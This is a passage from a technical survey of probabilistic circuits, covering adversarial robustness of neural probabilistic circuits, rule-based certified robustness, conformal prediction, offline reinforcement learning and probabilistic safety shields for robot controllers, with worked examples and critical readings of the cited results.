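A circuit can also learn its knowledge from data instead of following a fixed rule. In a neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), a network estimates attributes of an image, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign, and a circuit represents the joint distribution of the attributes and the class. For attributes A₁, …, A_K, the system predicts class y with probability

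P(y | x) = Σₐ P(A₁ = a₁ | x) × … × P(A_K = a_K | x) × P(y | a),

where the sum runs over all combinations a of attribute values. The network supplies the first K factors and the circuit supplies the last.

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that the circuit cannot amplify an attack on the network. If an attacker changes the image from x to x′, then

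D(P(Y | x), P(Y | x′)) ≤ Σₖ D(P(Aₖ | x), P(Aₖ | x′)),

where D is the total variation. (They state the result as an average over images of the worst allowed change.) If the attack moves the colour distribution by 0.1 and the shape distribution by 0.05, the class distribution moves by at most 0.15.

The proof relies on the prediction being a weighted average of the probabilities P(y | a). The attack moves weight from some combinations of attributes to others. Since each P(y | a) lies between 0 and 1, moving a share s of the weight changes the average by at most s. This holds for any fixed table of conditional probabilities, so it does not depend on the circuit being tractable. A linear predictor, which many earlier designs use in place of the circuit, has no such limit because it can multiply a small change in an attribute by a large coefficient.

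The theorem assumes that the attributes are independent given the image. The system multiplies the attribute probabilities whether or not this is true, so the bound on how far its output can move still holds if the assumption is false, but the output itself may be wrong. Suppose a sign in fog is equally likely to be a red octagon or a blue circle, and can be nothing else. The network reports 0.5 for each colour and each shape, so the system assigns a quarter of the total weight to a red circle, which is impossible.

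Chen and Zhao conclude that the robustness of the whole system depends only on the network that recognises the attributes. This goes further than the theorem, which gives only an upper limit. As an example, suppose three circuits recognise stop signs from a single attribute, "red", and an attack lowers the probability of "red" from 0.9 to 0.7.

| P(stop sign, given red) | P(stop sign, given not red) | P(stop sign) before | P(stop sign) after | Change | Decision |
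|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Same |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.06 | Same |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Reversed |

All three systems use the same network and stay within the limit of 0.20, but their outputs move by different amounts. Only the third system's decision changes, even though its output moves half as far as the first's. Whether a decision changes depends on its margin, which the circuit helps determine.

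The bound also becomes useless with many attributes. Ten attributes that each move by 0.1 give a bound of 1, which is the largest possible total variation. To certify a particular image with the theorem, an engineer would need a proven limit on how far each attribute can move, which requires verifying the neural network. Chen and Zhao's experiments measure accuracy under attack and do not compute such certificates.

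### Correcting errors class by class

RNPC, Chen and Zhao's robust version of their model, is further evidence that robustness depends on more than the network. It uses the same trained network and circuit but combines their outputs differently. The method resembles an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recognise a message even after a few of its bits have flipped.

Suppose there are two kinds of sign, with attributes (0,0,0) and (1,1,1), and the network gives each correct attribute of the first sign a probability of 0.95. An attack then lowers the probability of the correct first attribute to 0.05. The correct combination now has 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 4.5% of the weight, and more than 95% goes to combinations that match neither sign, such as (1,0,0). The circuit's predictions for these combinations are unreliable because it has seen no examples of them.

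RNPC assigns each of these combinations to the nearest sign. After the attack, the combinations that differ from (0,0,0) in at most one attribute still hold 91% of the weight, so the system still recognises the sign. In general, if the attribute combinations of different classes differ in at least d attributes, RNPC can assign combinations with up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, to the correct class. Chen and Zhao call this maximum number of errors the radius.

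They tested both versions on four datasets. The attacks changed the image to make the network misread one attribute at a time.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Clean accuracy, NPC | Clean accuracy, RNPC | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | 3 | 99.32% | 99.37% | RNPC much higher |
| Sum of five digits | 5 | 99.40% | 99.51% | RNPC much higher |
| Synthetic faces | 4 | 99.95% | 99.95% | Nearly equal |
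| Traffic signs | 3 | 99.57% | 99.49% | Nearly equal |

On five digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.11, NPC's accuracy fell below 40% while RNPC's stayed above 80%. Both systems used the same network and circuit, so the difference comes entirely from how the systems combine the outputs.

The method can fail on the traffic sign dataset, where diamond-shaped signs are always white. Chen and Zhao suspect that the network learned to use one attribute as a clue to the other. An attack on a single attribute therefore also caused errors in others, and the number of errors could exceed the radius of one. Training the network on attacked images reduced this effect and made both versions more robust.

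RNPC appears to lose almost no clean accuracy, but Chen and Zhao built the datasets to suit the method by allowing only combinations of attributes that keep the classes far apart. In the original traffic-sign dataset, some classes differ in only one attribute, so the radius is zero and RNPC cannot correct any errors. Chen and Zhao mention repeating an attribute as a naive way to increase the distance, but this would not help against an attack on that attribute, because all the copies would be wrong together. Additional attributes would help only if the attacker could not change them along with the others.

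Setting the radius too high reduces accuracy. With five digits and a radius of five, every combination counts as close to every class, so the system's output does not depend on the image. Its accuracy was 29.9% both with and without an attack. Such a system is perfectly robust by Chen and Zhao's measure because its output never changes.

Chen and Zhao's theoretical comparison of the two versions supports RNPC less than the experiments do. It assumes that no allowed change to the image can alter the probability of an attribute value by more than a factor of e^ε. With α = e^(Kε) − 1, they bound the change in RNPC's output by α, and the change in NPC's output by α times half the number of attribute combinations, which is 50,000α for five digits with ten possible values each. But the number of combinations need not appear in NPC's bound, because under the same assumption the probability of each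 combination changes by at most α times its original value. These probabilities add up to one, so the total variation is at most α/2, which is smaller than RNPC's bound of α.

The attacks also targeted the network's attribute predictions rather than the final class. An attacker who targets the whole system might find more damaging images, so the accuracy figures are not a lower bound on RNPC's performance.

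### Rules that raise certified robustness

Logical rules can produce larger certificates if they check the outputs of several networks against one another. Yang and colleagues train a separate network for each of 18 primate species and seven broader groups, such as apes and monkeys. They connect the networks with rules, for example that a gorilla is a great ape and that no animal is both a monkey and a lemur. To make the system classify a gorilla as a siamang (a lesser ape), an attacker would have to change the outputs of the networks for the broader groups as well.

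The proof has two stages. Randomised smoothing first limits how far each network's output can move. If a smoothed network gives probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, a change to the image of size C leaves the probability between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.9, a change as large as σ can lower the probability to 0.61, and a change twice as large can lower it to 0.24.

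The second stage passes these ranges through the rules. Yang and colleagues use a Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight and assigns higher probability to combinations that satisfy more heavily weighted rules. Its output is a ratio of two sums. Bounding each sum separately would loosen the bound by allowing different network errors in the numerator and the denominator, the same problem that arose with conditional probabilities in credal SPNs. The algorithm reduces this looseness by adding a term λᵢεᵢ for each network's error εᵢ to the logarithms of both sums. These terms cancel if the errors agree. Every choice of λ gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can search for one that gives a tight bound. The method assumes that exact inference is available, which a tractable model makes feasible.

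The table shows the share of predictions that were correct and certified, for σ = 0.12.

| Size of the change | Share of networks under attack | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 10% | 88.5% | 57.2% |
| 0.12 | 50% | 62.4% | 57.1% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 78.9% | 23.4% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 35.9% | 22.7% |

Without an attack, the rules raised accuracy from 96.4% to 96.7%. The large gains under attack depend on most of the networks not being attacked. That is reasonable to assume for a robot whose radar and camera feed different networks, since an attacker might reach only one of them. It is much less reasonable if all the networks receive the same camera image, because any change to the image reaches all of them.

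In the first row, the system with rules had certificates for 94.2% of predictions, so 5.7% of predictions were certified but wrong.

Yang and colleagues attacked every network in a second experiment, which extracted stock prices from news articles. Rules required the prices on consecutive days to agree with the reported rise or fall. When the attack lowered each network's confidence in its top answer by 0.5, the certified share was 100% with the rules and 94.7% without them. When it lowered confidence by 0.9, the certified share was 58.8% with the rules and 38.4% without them. The attack changed the confidence values directly, so the results show the effect of the rules but not how large a change to the text the whole system could withstand.

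### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) uses circuits for the reasoning stage because exact inference in a Markov logic network can take exponential time and approximate inference introduces errors. The system uses conformal prediction to output a set of possible labels instead of a single one. It scores how badly the correct label fits each image in a calibration set, and finds a threshold that about 90% of the scores fall at or below. For a new image, it outputs every label whose score is at or below that threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 90%.

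An attack breaks this condition, because the altered images no longer resemble the calibration images. COLEP therefore computes the worst score each calibration image could receive under an allowed change, and sets the threshold from those scores. The resulting sets are larger but keep the 90% guarantee for changes up to the stated size.

The circuits adjust the network's probabilities before this step. Suppose an attack makes a network report a stop sign with probability 0.9 when the image shows a speed limit, while another network correctly reports that the sign is not an octagon. The rule "a stop sign is an octagon", with weight w, changes the probability to

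0.9/(0.1e^w + 0.9).

Kang and colleagues use a weight of 1.5, which gives 0.67. A single rule thus weakens the wrong answer without reversing it. The system combines several circuits with different kinds of rules, such as shape, colour and content.

Under this rule, raising the probability of "stop sign" or of "octagon" always raises the corrected probability of a stop sign, so the two upper limits give its upper bound. For larger sets of rules, Kang and colleagues derive a formula that bounds the corrected probabilities using the limits on the network outputs, without checking every combination of those limits.

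Like COLEP, the earlier method RSCP uses randomised smoothing, but it has no rules. Under a strong combination of attacks with changes of size 0.25, both methods met the 90% target, and COLEP did so with smaller sets.

| Dataset | RSCP: correct label in set | RSCP: labels per set | COLEP: correct label in set | COLEP: labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (12 classes) | 96.8% | 2.36 | 97.0% | 2.13 |
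| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 91.0% | 3.56 | 92.3% | 2.55 |
| Animals (50 classes) | 92.3% | 5.98 | 95.2% | 4.57 |

A robot could use such a set cautiously by braking whenever "obstacle" is among the labels, and smaller sets would mean fewer unnecessary stops. But the guarantee holds only on average over all images, so the sets could include "obstacle" for fewer than 90% of the images that contain one. Even 90% would be far too low for a safety system.

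It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the circuits. COLEP has up to 187 hand-written rules and extra networks trained on extra labels, while RSCP has neither. Yang and colleagues also obtained large gains using rules without a probabilistic circuit. The circuit's specific contribution is fast, exact reasoning. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the system took 15.7 milliseconds, compared with 15.5 for a standard network. The certificates take far longer because randomised smoothing requires 100,000 noisy evaluations.

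The circuits are fast only when there are few symbols. In Kang and colleagues' construction, each circuit has a product node for every combination of classes and attributes. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 alone give 1,024 combinations, and each attribute doubles that number. Chen and Zhao criticise this design because it stores the joint distribution as a list of values instead of using the circuit's structure to represent it compactly. Compiling the rules into a decision diagram, as Manginas and colleagues do, can avoid the list if the rules have a small diagram.

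## Probabilistic circuits inside planning and safety shields

A circuit can help choose a robot's actions as well as interpret its sensor readings. Robotics researchers first used circuits for interpretation. Pronobis and Rao (2016), in *Learning Deep Generative Spatial Models for Mobile Robots*, trained an SPN on laser scans of the area within five metres of a robot. The same network classified the type of place, detected types missing from its training data and filled in parts of the scene the laser had not reached, but it did not choose the robot's movements.

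Sum-product-max networks add decisions to an SPN. A max node has one child for each possible command and takes the largest of their values, and a utility leaf holds the value of an outcome. Suppose the warehouse robot loses 100 points for a collision and 1 for an unnecessary stop. When the radar returns an echo and the camera detects nothing, the probability of an obstacle is 0.51. Driving on then loses 51 points on average and braking loses 0.49, so the max node selects braking.

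Tatavarti, Doshi and Hayes (2020), in *Recurrent Sum-Product-Max Networks for Decision Making in Perfectly-Observed Environments*, extended sum-product-max networks to sequences of decisions by repeating a template once per time step. They proved that if the template meets certain structural conditions, the full network is valid for any number of steps, meaning that it correctly computes the highest expected utility. The theorem covers only this calculation, not the accuracy of the learned model. If the network has learned the wrong braking distance for a robot, it will correctly compute the best policy for that distance, which may not be the best one for the real robot.

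### Choosing actions with a high expected return

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from rewards, and its return is the sum of its future rewards. Offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed log of past behaviour. One popular approach fits a sequence model, such as a transformer, to the logged states, actions and rewards, then uses it to generate actions that lead to high returns.

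*A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that such models often fail at the second step. On simulated walking robots, two widely used models could tell good actions from bad, but the actions they generated ranked on average only around the 70th percentile of estimated returns.

Both common ways to generate the actions have a weakness. The Decision Transformer conditions actions on a high return, which favours gambles. If one action returns 100 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always returns 60, conditioning on a return of 100 selects the gamble. The Trajectory Transformer samples typical actions and discards those with a low expected return. This wastes most samples when an action has many components, such as a torque for each joint, and few combinations work well.

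Trifle, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a circuit to improve the samples. A transformer generates an action one component at a time, but the value of each component depends on those still to come. Trifle therefore multiplies the transformer's probability for component aᵢ by a correction from the circuit:

new probability of aᵢ ∝ P_transformer(aᵢ | s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) × P_circuit(V ≥ v | s, a₁, …, aᵢ).

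Here, s is the state, V is the return and v is a threshold. The circuit computes the correction, a conditional probability, by summing over all the components not yet chosen. A transformer gives exact probabilities only for the next component, so it would have to estimate this sum by sampling.

Suppose the robot sets the speed of its left wheel and then of its right wheel, and the log contains these four combinations:

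| Left wheel | Right wheel | Share of the log | P(high return) | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Fast | Slow | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Slow | Slow | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Slow | Fast | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The left wheel runs at "fast" and "slow" equally often. The chance of a high return is 0.26 after "fast" and 0.42 after "slow", so the correction lowers the probability of "fast" from 0.50 to 0.38. A second correction then raises the probability of a matching speed for the right wheel. Together, the two corrections raise the chance of a high return from 0.34 to 0.55.

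This correction favors actions with a high probability of passing the threshold, which don't necessarily have a high expected return. Liu and colleagues proved that sampling exactly from the actions whose expected return is high enough is NP-hard, even for a naive Bayes model. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number n becomes a yes/no component of the action, where "yes" adds n to the log-odds of a good outcome and "no" subtracts it.

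With a threshold of 2/3, an action qualifies if its log-odds are at least 0.69, which means at least 1 because they are whole numbers here. Reversing every choice in an action flips the sign of its log-odds and gives an equally probable action. The qualifying actions therefore have a total probability of exactly one half, unless some action has log-odds of zero, as "yes, yes, no" does for the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Such an action splits the numbers into two sets with equal sums, so computing the total probability would solve the partition problem. Finding the best action is easy, since it is "yes" to every choice, but summing over only the actions that pass a threshold is hard.

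Trifle therefore treats the corrected samples as candidates and rejects any whose expected return is too low. It extends the best candidates over further steps, executes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

If the logged returns come from a poor controller, Trifle adds up the expected rewards over several steps instead. These rewards depend on future states, which a circuit can sum out but a transformer has to sample. The expected total is exact under the learned circuit because it equals the sum of the expected rewards, even when the rewards depend on one another. To compute the probability that the total exceeds v, Liu and colleagues assume the rewards are independent, which introduces an error in random environments.

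### Results on simulated robots

The main tests covered three simulated walking robots with three logs each. A random controller scores 0 and a well-trained one scores 100. Adding the circuit raised the Trajectory Transformer's average score from 78.9 to 83.1, and that of a variant with better return estimates from 74.3 to 77.4. The best method without a circuit averaged 81.8. Some version of Trifle had the highest printed score on six of the nine tasks, although Liu and colleagues count seven.

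Exact sums should help most when actions have random effects. In one test, a simulated taxi moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and the training log came from a poor controller with an average return of −128. Trifle with multi-step estimates did best, followed by Trifle with single-step estimates, then the Trajectory Transformer and the Decision Transformer. On a slippery grid where a move went as intended a third of the time, all methods performed nearly optimally when the log contained many successes. With worse logs, the two transformers' performance dropped quickly, while Trifle's did not.

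Liu and colleagues also limited the torque on the walking robots' feet to 0.5.

| Robot | Trifle | Trajectory Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 81.9 ± 4.8 | 77.8 ± 5.4 |
| Hopper | 109.6 ± 2.4 | 100.0 ± 4.2 |
| Walker2d | 105.1 ± 2.3 | 103.6 ± 4.9 |

Only the Hopper result shows a difference larger than the spread between runs. Any program can enforce a torque limit by discarding commands that exceed it, but the circuit also takes the limit into account when choosing the other torques.

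Exact inference improves Trifle's choice of actions but does not certify closed-loop safety. The torque limit restricts only the commands, so a robot can stay within it and still fall over. A policy that rarely causes collisions can also have a high expected return if most of its deliveries are fast. The learned circuit, which represents each continuous quantity by 100 levels, may also model the robot inaccurately.

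### Reweighting actions by their safety

A shield blocks or reweights a controller's actions according to a safety specification. Traditional shields label each action safe or unsafe and reject the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses probabilities instead. As in the system that checked driving rules, neural networks supply the probabilities of facts such as "obstacle ahead" to a circuit compiled from an engineer's rules. The circuit computes P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s.

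Let π(a | s) be the probability that the original controller chooses a. The probability that it chooses a and that a is safe is the product π(a | s) P(safe | s, a). Adding up these products over all actions gives the overall probability of a safe choice:

P_π(safe | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(safe | s, a).

By Bayes' rule, dividing each product by this sum gives the probability of each action on condition that the choice is safe. This is the shielded policy:

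π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s).

Suppose the robot's networks assign probability 0.8 to an obstacle ahead and 0.2 to one on the left. Driving into an obstacle ahead causes a crash 90% of the time, steering into one on the left always causes a crash, and braking is safe. Driving on is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

| Action | Original probability | P(safe) | Product | Shielded probability |
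|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.168 | 0.33 |
| Steer left | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.47 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.508. The shield roughly halves the probability of driving on, but the robot still drives on a third of the time, and each time it has a 72% chance of crashing. The shield removes an action only if the action has zero probability of being safe. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the occasional unsafe action as useful, because the controller can learn from it.

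Yang, Marra and colleagues proved that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original. If X is the safety probability of an action drawn from the original policy, the original policy's safety is E[X] and the shielded policy's is E[X²]/E[X]. The difference is the variance of X divided by its mean, which cannot be negative. If all actions are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing. In the example, safety rises from 0.51 to 0.67. The theorem guarantees no minimum level of safety, and it holds only for safety as calculated by the shield's own model.

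### Violations during training

Because the circuit consists of sums and products, a training algorithm can pass gradients through it and train the controller with the shield in place. Yang, Marra and colleagues also added a penalty for unsafe policies. They tested the method on two versions each of three games: collecting stars while avoiding fires, avoiding moving ghosts in Pacman, and keeping a racing car off the grass. The table compares the method with an unshielded controller and a shield that rejects actions, with noisy sensors for both shields. Returns and violations are normalised, and violations are totalled over training.

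| Task | Return: no shield | Return: rejecting | Return: probabilistic | Violations: no shield | Violations: rejecting | Violations: probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car racing 1 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
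| Car racing 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

On average, the probabilistic shield cut violations from 0.78 to 0.33 with no loss of return, while the rejecting shield cut them to 0.55. But many violations remained, as a score of 0.65 in the first Pacman version corresponds to about 4,550 of them. The circuit accounts for only part of the reduction, since average violations were 0.49 with the shield but no penalty, and 0.55 with the penalty alone.

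The car's rules covered the position of the grass but not the car's speed. As a result, even with perfect sensors, the rejecting shield caused more violations than no shield (0.84 compared with 0.60 on the smoother track). The figure for the probabilistic shield was 0.21, partly because the controller could learn from its mistakes.

Most of these shields check only the next action, so they can approve a command that makes a later crash unavoidable. The rules can cover further steps, but Yang, Marra and colleagues found that this made the circuit grow very quickly in Pacman.

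| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | Not measured |

At these speeds, a robot that makes several decisions a second could look only two steps ahead.

### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) avoid the large circuit in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* by judging whole manoeuvres, called options, such as "drive to the next junction". They define an option's safety by multiplying the safety probabilities of the steps in each way it could unfold, then averaging these products.

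Suppose the direct route to a shelf has three steps with safety probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, and a detour has four steps of 0.97 each. A shield based only on the next step gives slightly more weight to the direct route. Over the whole manoeuvre, the direct route is safe with probability 0.56 and the detour with probability 0.89. If the controller originally chose each route half the time, the option shield lowers the direct route's share to 39%, so here too the controller can still choose the more dangerous route.

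When each step can have several outcomes, option safety follows a recursion:

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s, a) × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) P(safe | s′, o))].

Here o is the option, a is its next action, s′ is the state that follows and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. For the direct route, working backwards gives 0.60, then 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, then 0.99 × 0.57 = 0.56.

Ascari and colleagues proved that if no option lasts more than N steps, repeating this calculation reaches the same solution within N rounds, whatever the starting values. Option safety is therefore well defined, but the theorem does not limit how often the shielded controller breaks the rules. Option safety also ignores what happens after the option ends, so a manoeuvre can count as safe even if it leads to a junction with no safe exit.

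The recursion averages over next states, whose probabilities the robot does not know. Ascari and colleagues therefore train a neural network, called a critic, to estimate option safety from observed transitions. A circuit still computes the safety of each step, but the long-range estimate is no longer exact.

The experiments used a simulated city with four options, one for each compass direction. On the larger map, the controller had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians on the shortest route. On the smaller map, the agent repeated its previous action 30% of the time, as if it had inertia.

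| Comparison | Reduction in violations, critic trained in advance | Reduction, critic trained alongside the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Large map, options without a shield | Near-zero violations | 87% |
| Large map, options with a cost limit | Near-zero violations | 83% |
| Small map, shield for single actions | 98% | 75% |
| Small map, options with a cost limit | 99% | 80% |

The shield for single actions also had few violations on the large map, but its controller never learned to reach the goal. In tuning runs on that map, the method with a cost limit had about 770 violations, so an 83% reduction would still leave about 130. The tests also assumed correct rules, noise-free sensors and ready-made options, which made them much easier than a real warehouse.

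### The missing closed-loop certificate

No controller built on an SPN or another probabilistic circuit appears to have a proof of closed-loop safety, whereas small deep controllers have such proofs in the form of Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) adds probabilistic closed-loop guarantees for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using a model of how the aircraft move.

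The closest examples use logical circuits and no probabilities. *Spectra* (2019) describes a tool that takes a specification and produces a controller that satisfies it by construction, if one exists. The tool can store the controller as two binary decision diagrams, one for the allowed starting states and one for the allowed transitions. *Nonuniform abstractions, refinement and controller synthesis with novel BDD encodings* (Bulancea, 2018) uses decision diagrams to represent a finite model of a physical plant, from which a program can construct such a controller.

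Exact probabilistic inference could still contribute to a closed-loop guarantee. If an engineer fixes the controller and models the plant with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, the closed loop is a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. In *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference*, Holtzen, Junges and colleagues (2021) compute the exact probability that such a chain reaches a given set of states within h steps. Their tool, Rubicon, compiles the paths that reach those states into a decision diagram and adds up the paths' probabilities.

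The Rubicon paper uses an example in which factories independently go on strike and return to work, and the task is to compute the probability that all of them are on strike at once. The same mathematics would describe a robot's sensors failing and recovering. For ten factories, a standard representation of the transition probabilities needs 1.9 million nodes, because nearly every combination has its own probability. Standard tools could not handle more than 15 factories, while Rubicon handled systems with an order of magnitude more states. Rubicon benefits from independence between the parts, as a product node does.

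Applied to a controller, this calculation would give the exact probability of a collision within a limited time. It would sum over disturbances weighted by their probabilities, so it would not prove safety for every allowed disturbance. Holtzen and colleagues do not apply the method to a learned controller.

Some shields without probabilistic circuits already have guarantees for the whole run. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, analyse a shield that blocks an action if the lowest achievable risk after it exceeds a fixed limit λ. If the robot perceives its state perfectly, starts safely and always has an allowed action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

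1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

At five decisions a second, an eight-hour shift has 144,000 steps. With λ at one in a million, the bound for the shift is 13%. Scarbro and colleagues point out that earlier shields, which compared each action with the safest one available, could not give such a bound, because even the safest action may be dangerous. The probabilistic logic shield has the same weakness, since it also judges actions relative to one another. With a fixed limit, however, the robot may reach a state where the shield blocks every action and a person has to take over.

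### The safety model and its sensors

A shield can protect a robot only from dangers that its model describes and its sensors detect. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which tests shields in a driving simulator, calls reliance on a predefined model a fundamental limitation. If the real system departs from the model, the shield faces situations that are unreachable in the model.

Wrong sensor readings can make a shield harmful. Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead of the robot and none on the left, but the networks report a probability of 0.1 for an obstacle ahead and 0.9 for one on the left. The shield then raises the probability of driving on from 0.60 to 0.81. Under the shield's model, safety improves from 0.68 to 0.89, as the theorem guarantees, but the true chance of a crash rises from 54% to 73%.

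Defenders of shields can reply that a safety model is much smaller than a controller and easier to inspect. Yang, Marra and colleagues note that their rules need to cover only the parts of the environment that matter for safety. The program for the large city map has two rules for what is unsafe: moving into a cell with a pedestrian and moving into the military zone. A warehouse manager could read and correct such rules without knowing about neural networks.

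The racing game supports this reply. Its program classifies an action as unsafe if there is grass on exactly one side and the car accelerates or turns towards it. A reader can see that the rules use neither speed nor the sensor for grass in front of the car. Nobody could find an equivalent omission by reading the weights of a deep controller. But someone still has to inspect the program to find these omissions, and the program is short partly because of them.

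Formal methods can also address errors in the model's probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees safety during and after training if the environment is finite and the engineers know its safety-relevant dynamics. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each known probability with a set of possible values, much as a credal SPN does for weights. They prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for every value in the sets. If the sets come from data, the guarantee holds with high confidence. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt (2026) recomputes the shield as the estimates improve, so it can be strict at first and less restrictive later. The method still requires engineers to know which transitions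 are possible.

The reply is weaker for learned parts of the shield. In option shielding, the long-range judgement comes from a neural critic that is no easier to interpret than the controller. *ProSh* (2025) also uses a learned critic and has a formal guarantee, but the strength of that guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy.

Sensors are the hardest part to defend. The networks that Yang, Marra and colleagues used in their games were each more than 99% accurate on 100 test images. Even a network that makes no mistakes on 100 images could have a true error rate of about 3%. At that rate, a robot that makes several decisions a second would have an error every few seconds. Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction to produce a set of states the robot might be in, and allow an action only if it is acceptable in all of them. But the shield changes where the robot goes and therefore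 what it sees, so its images may no longer resemble the calibration images.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) states that the conditions an agent meets will never exactly match the data behind its perception model. It also examines a shield based only on which sensor readings are possible in each state, not on the probabilities of sensor errors. That shield is sound, but it can block so many actions that the agent cannot do its job.

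## What tractable models give up in expressiveness and accuracy

Most of the systems in the last two sections pair a circuit with a neural network that reads the images or proposes the actions, partly because the structure that makes sums fast to compute also limits what a circuit can represent. This limit can cause three problems. The circuit may need to be too large to store, a circuit of practical size may fit the data worse than a deep network, and a controller built on the circuit may make worse decisions. Each problem can occur without the others. For example, a circuit may model camera images badly because it predicts the texture of the floor poorly, while a controller that uses it still brakes at the right moments.

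### Tractable distributions without a small circuit

Suppose robots relay messages over radio links, and the links in use always form a spanning tree, which connects all the robots without loops. Ten robots have 45 possible links and 100 million possible spanning trees. Martens and Medabalimi (2014) studied the distribution that makes every such tree equally likely in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*.

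The marginals of a uniform distribution over spanning trees are easy to compute, because Kirchhoff's theorem gives the number of spanning trees as a determinant. For three robots that can all link to one another, the theorem uses a 3 × 3 matrix with each robot's number of possible links, 2, on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. Deleting one row and the matching column leaves a matrix with determinant 2 × 2 − (−1) × (−1) = 3, the number of trees. Merging the two robots joined by a particular link leaves two parallel links between the merged robot and the third, and each gives one tree containing the original link. Each link is therefore in two of the three trees, so it is in use with probability 2/3.

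Poon and Domingos had speculated that sum-product networks (SPNs) could efficiently represent every distribution with tractable marginals. Martens and Medabalimi disproved this using the uniform distribution over spanning trees of the complete graph on m vertices. An SPN needs at least 2^(m/30240) nodes to represent this distribution, or even to approximate it arbitrarily well.

The proof first splits any SPN of size s into a sum of at most s² products g × h, where g and h depend on separate groups of links and each group contains at least a third of them. No product is negative, so the products can't cancel, and each must be zero for every set of links that is not a tree. Suppose that, of the three links joining three robots, two are in g's group and one is in h's. Using all three links forms a loop, but neither factor depends on all three, so the product must be zero either whenever the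 first two are in use or whenever the third is. There are at least m³/60 such triples of robots, and together they restrict each product to an exponentially small share of the trees. Covering all the trees therefore takes exponentially many products.

The bound is weak for graphs of ordinary size, since it passes a billion only at about 900,000 robots. Martens and Medabalimi expect that a tighter analysis would improve the constant. They also ask whether the distributions people want to model resemble this one at all, and leave the question open.

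They also show that some functions have small SPNs but no small tree-shaped ones. Checking in linear time whether a joint MAP decision is robust to weight errors requires a circuit that is both tree-shaped and deterministic, so engineers who want that certificate may need a larger circuit.

### The cost of determinism

Requiring determinism can by itself make a circuit much larger. *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) proves that for some functions, a smooth and decomposable circuit of polynomial size computes all marginals, but any such circuit that is also deterministic must be exponentially large.

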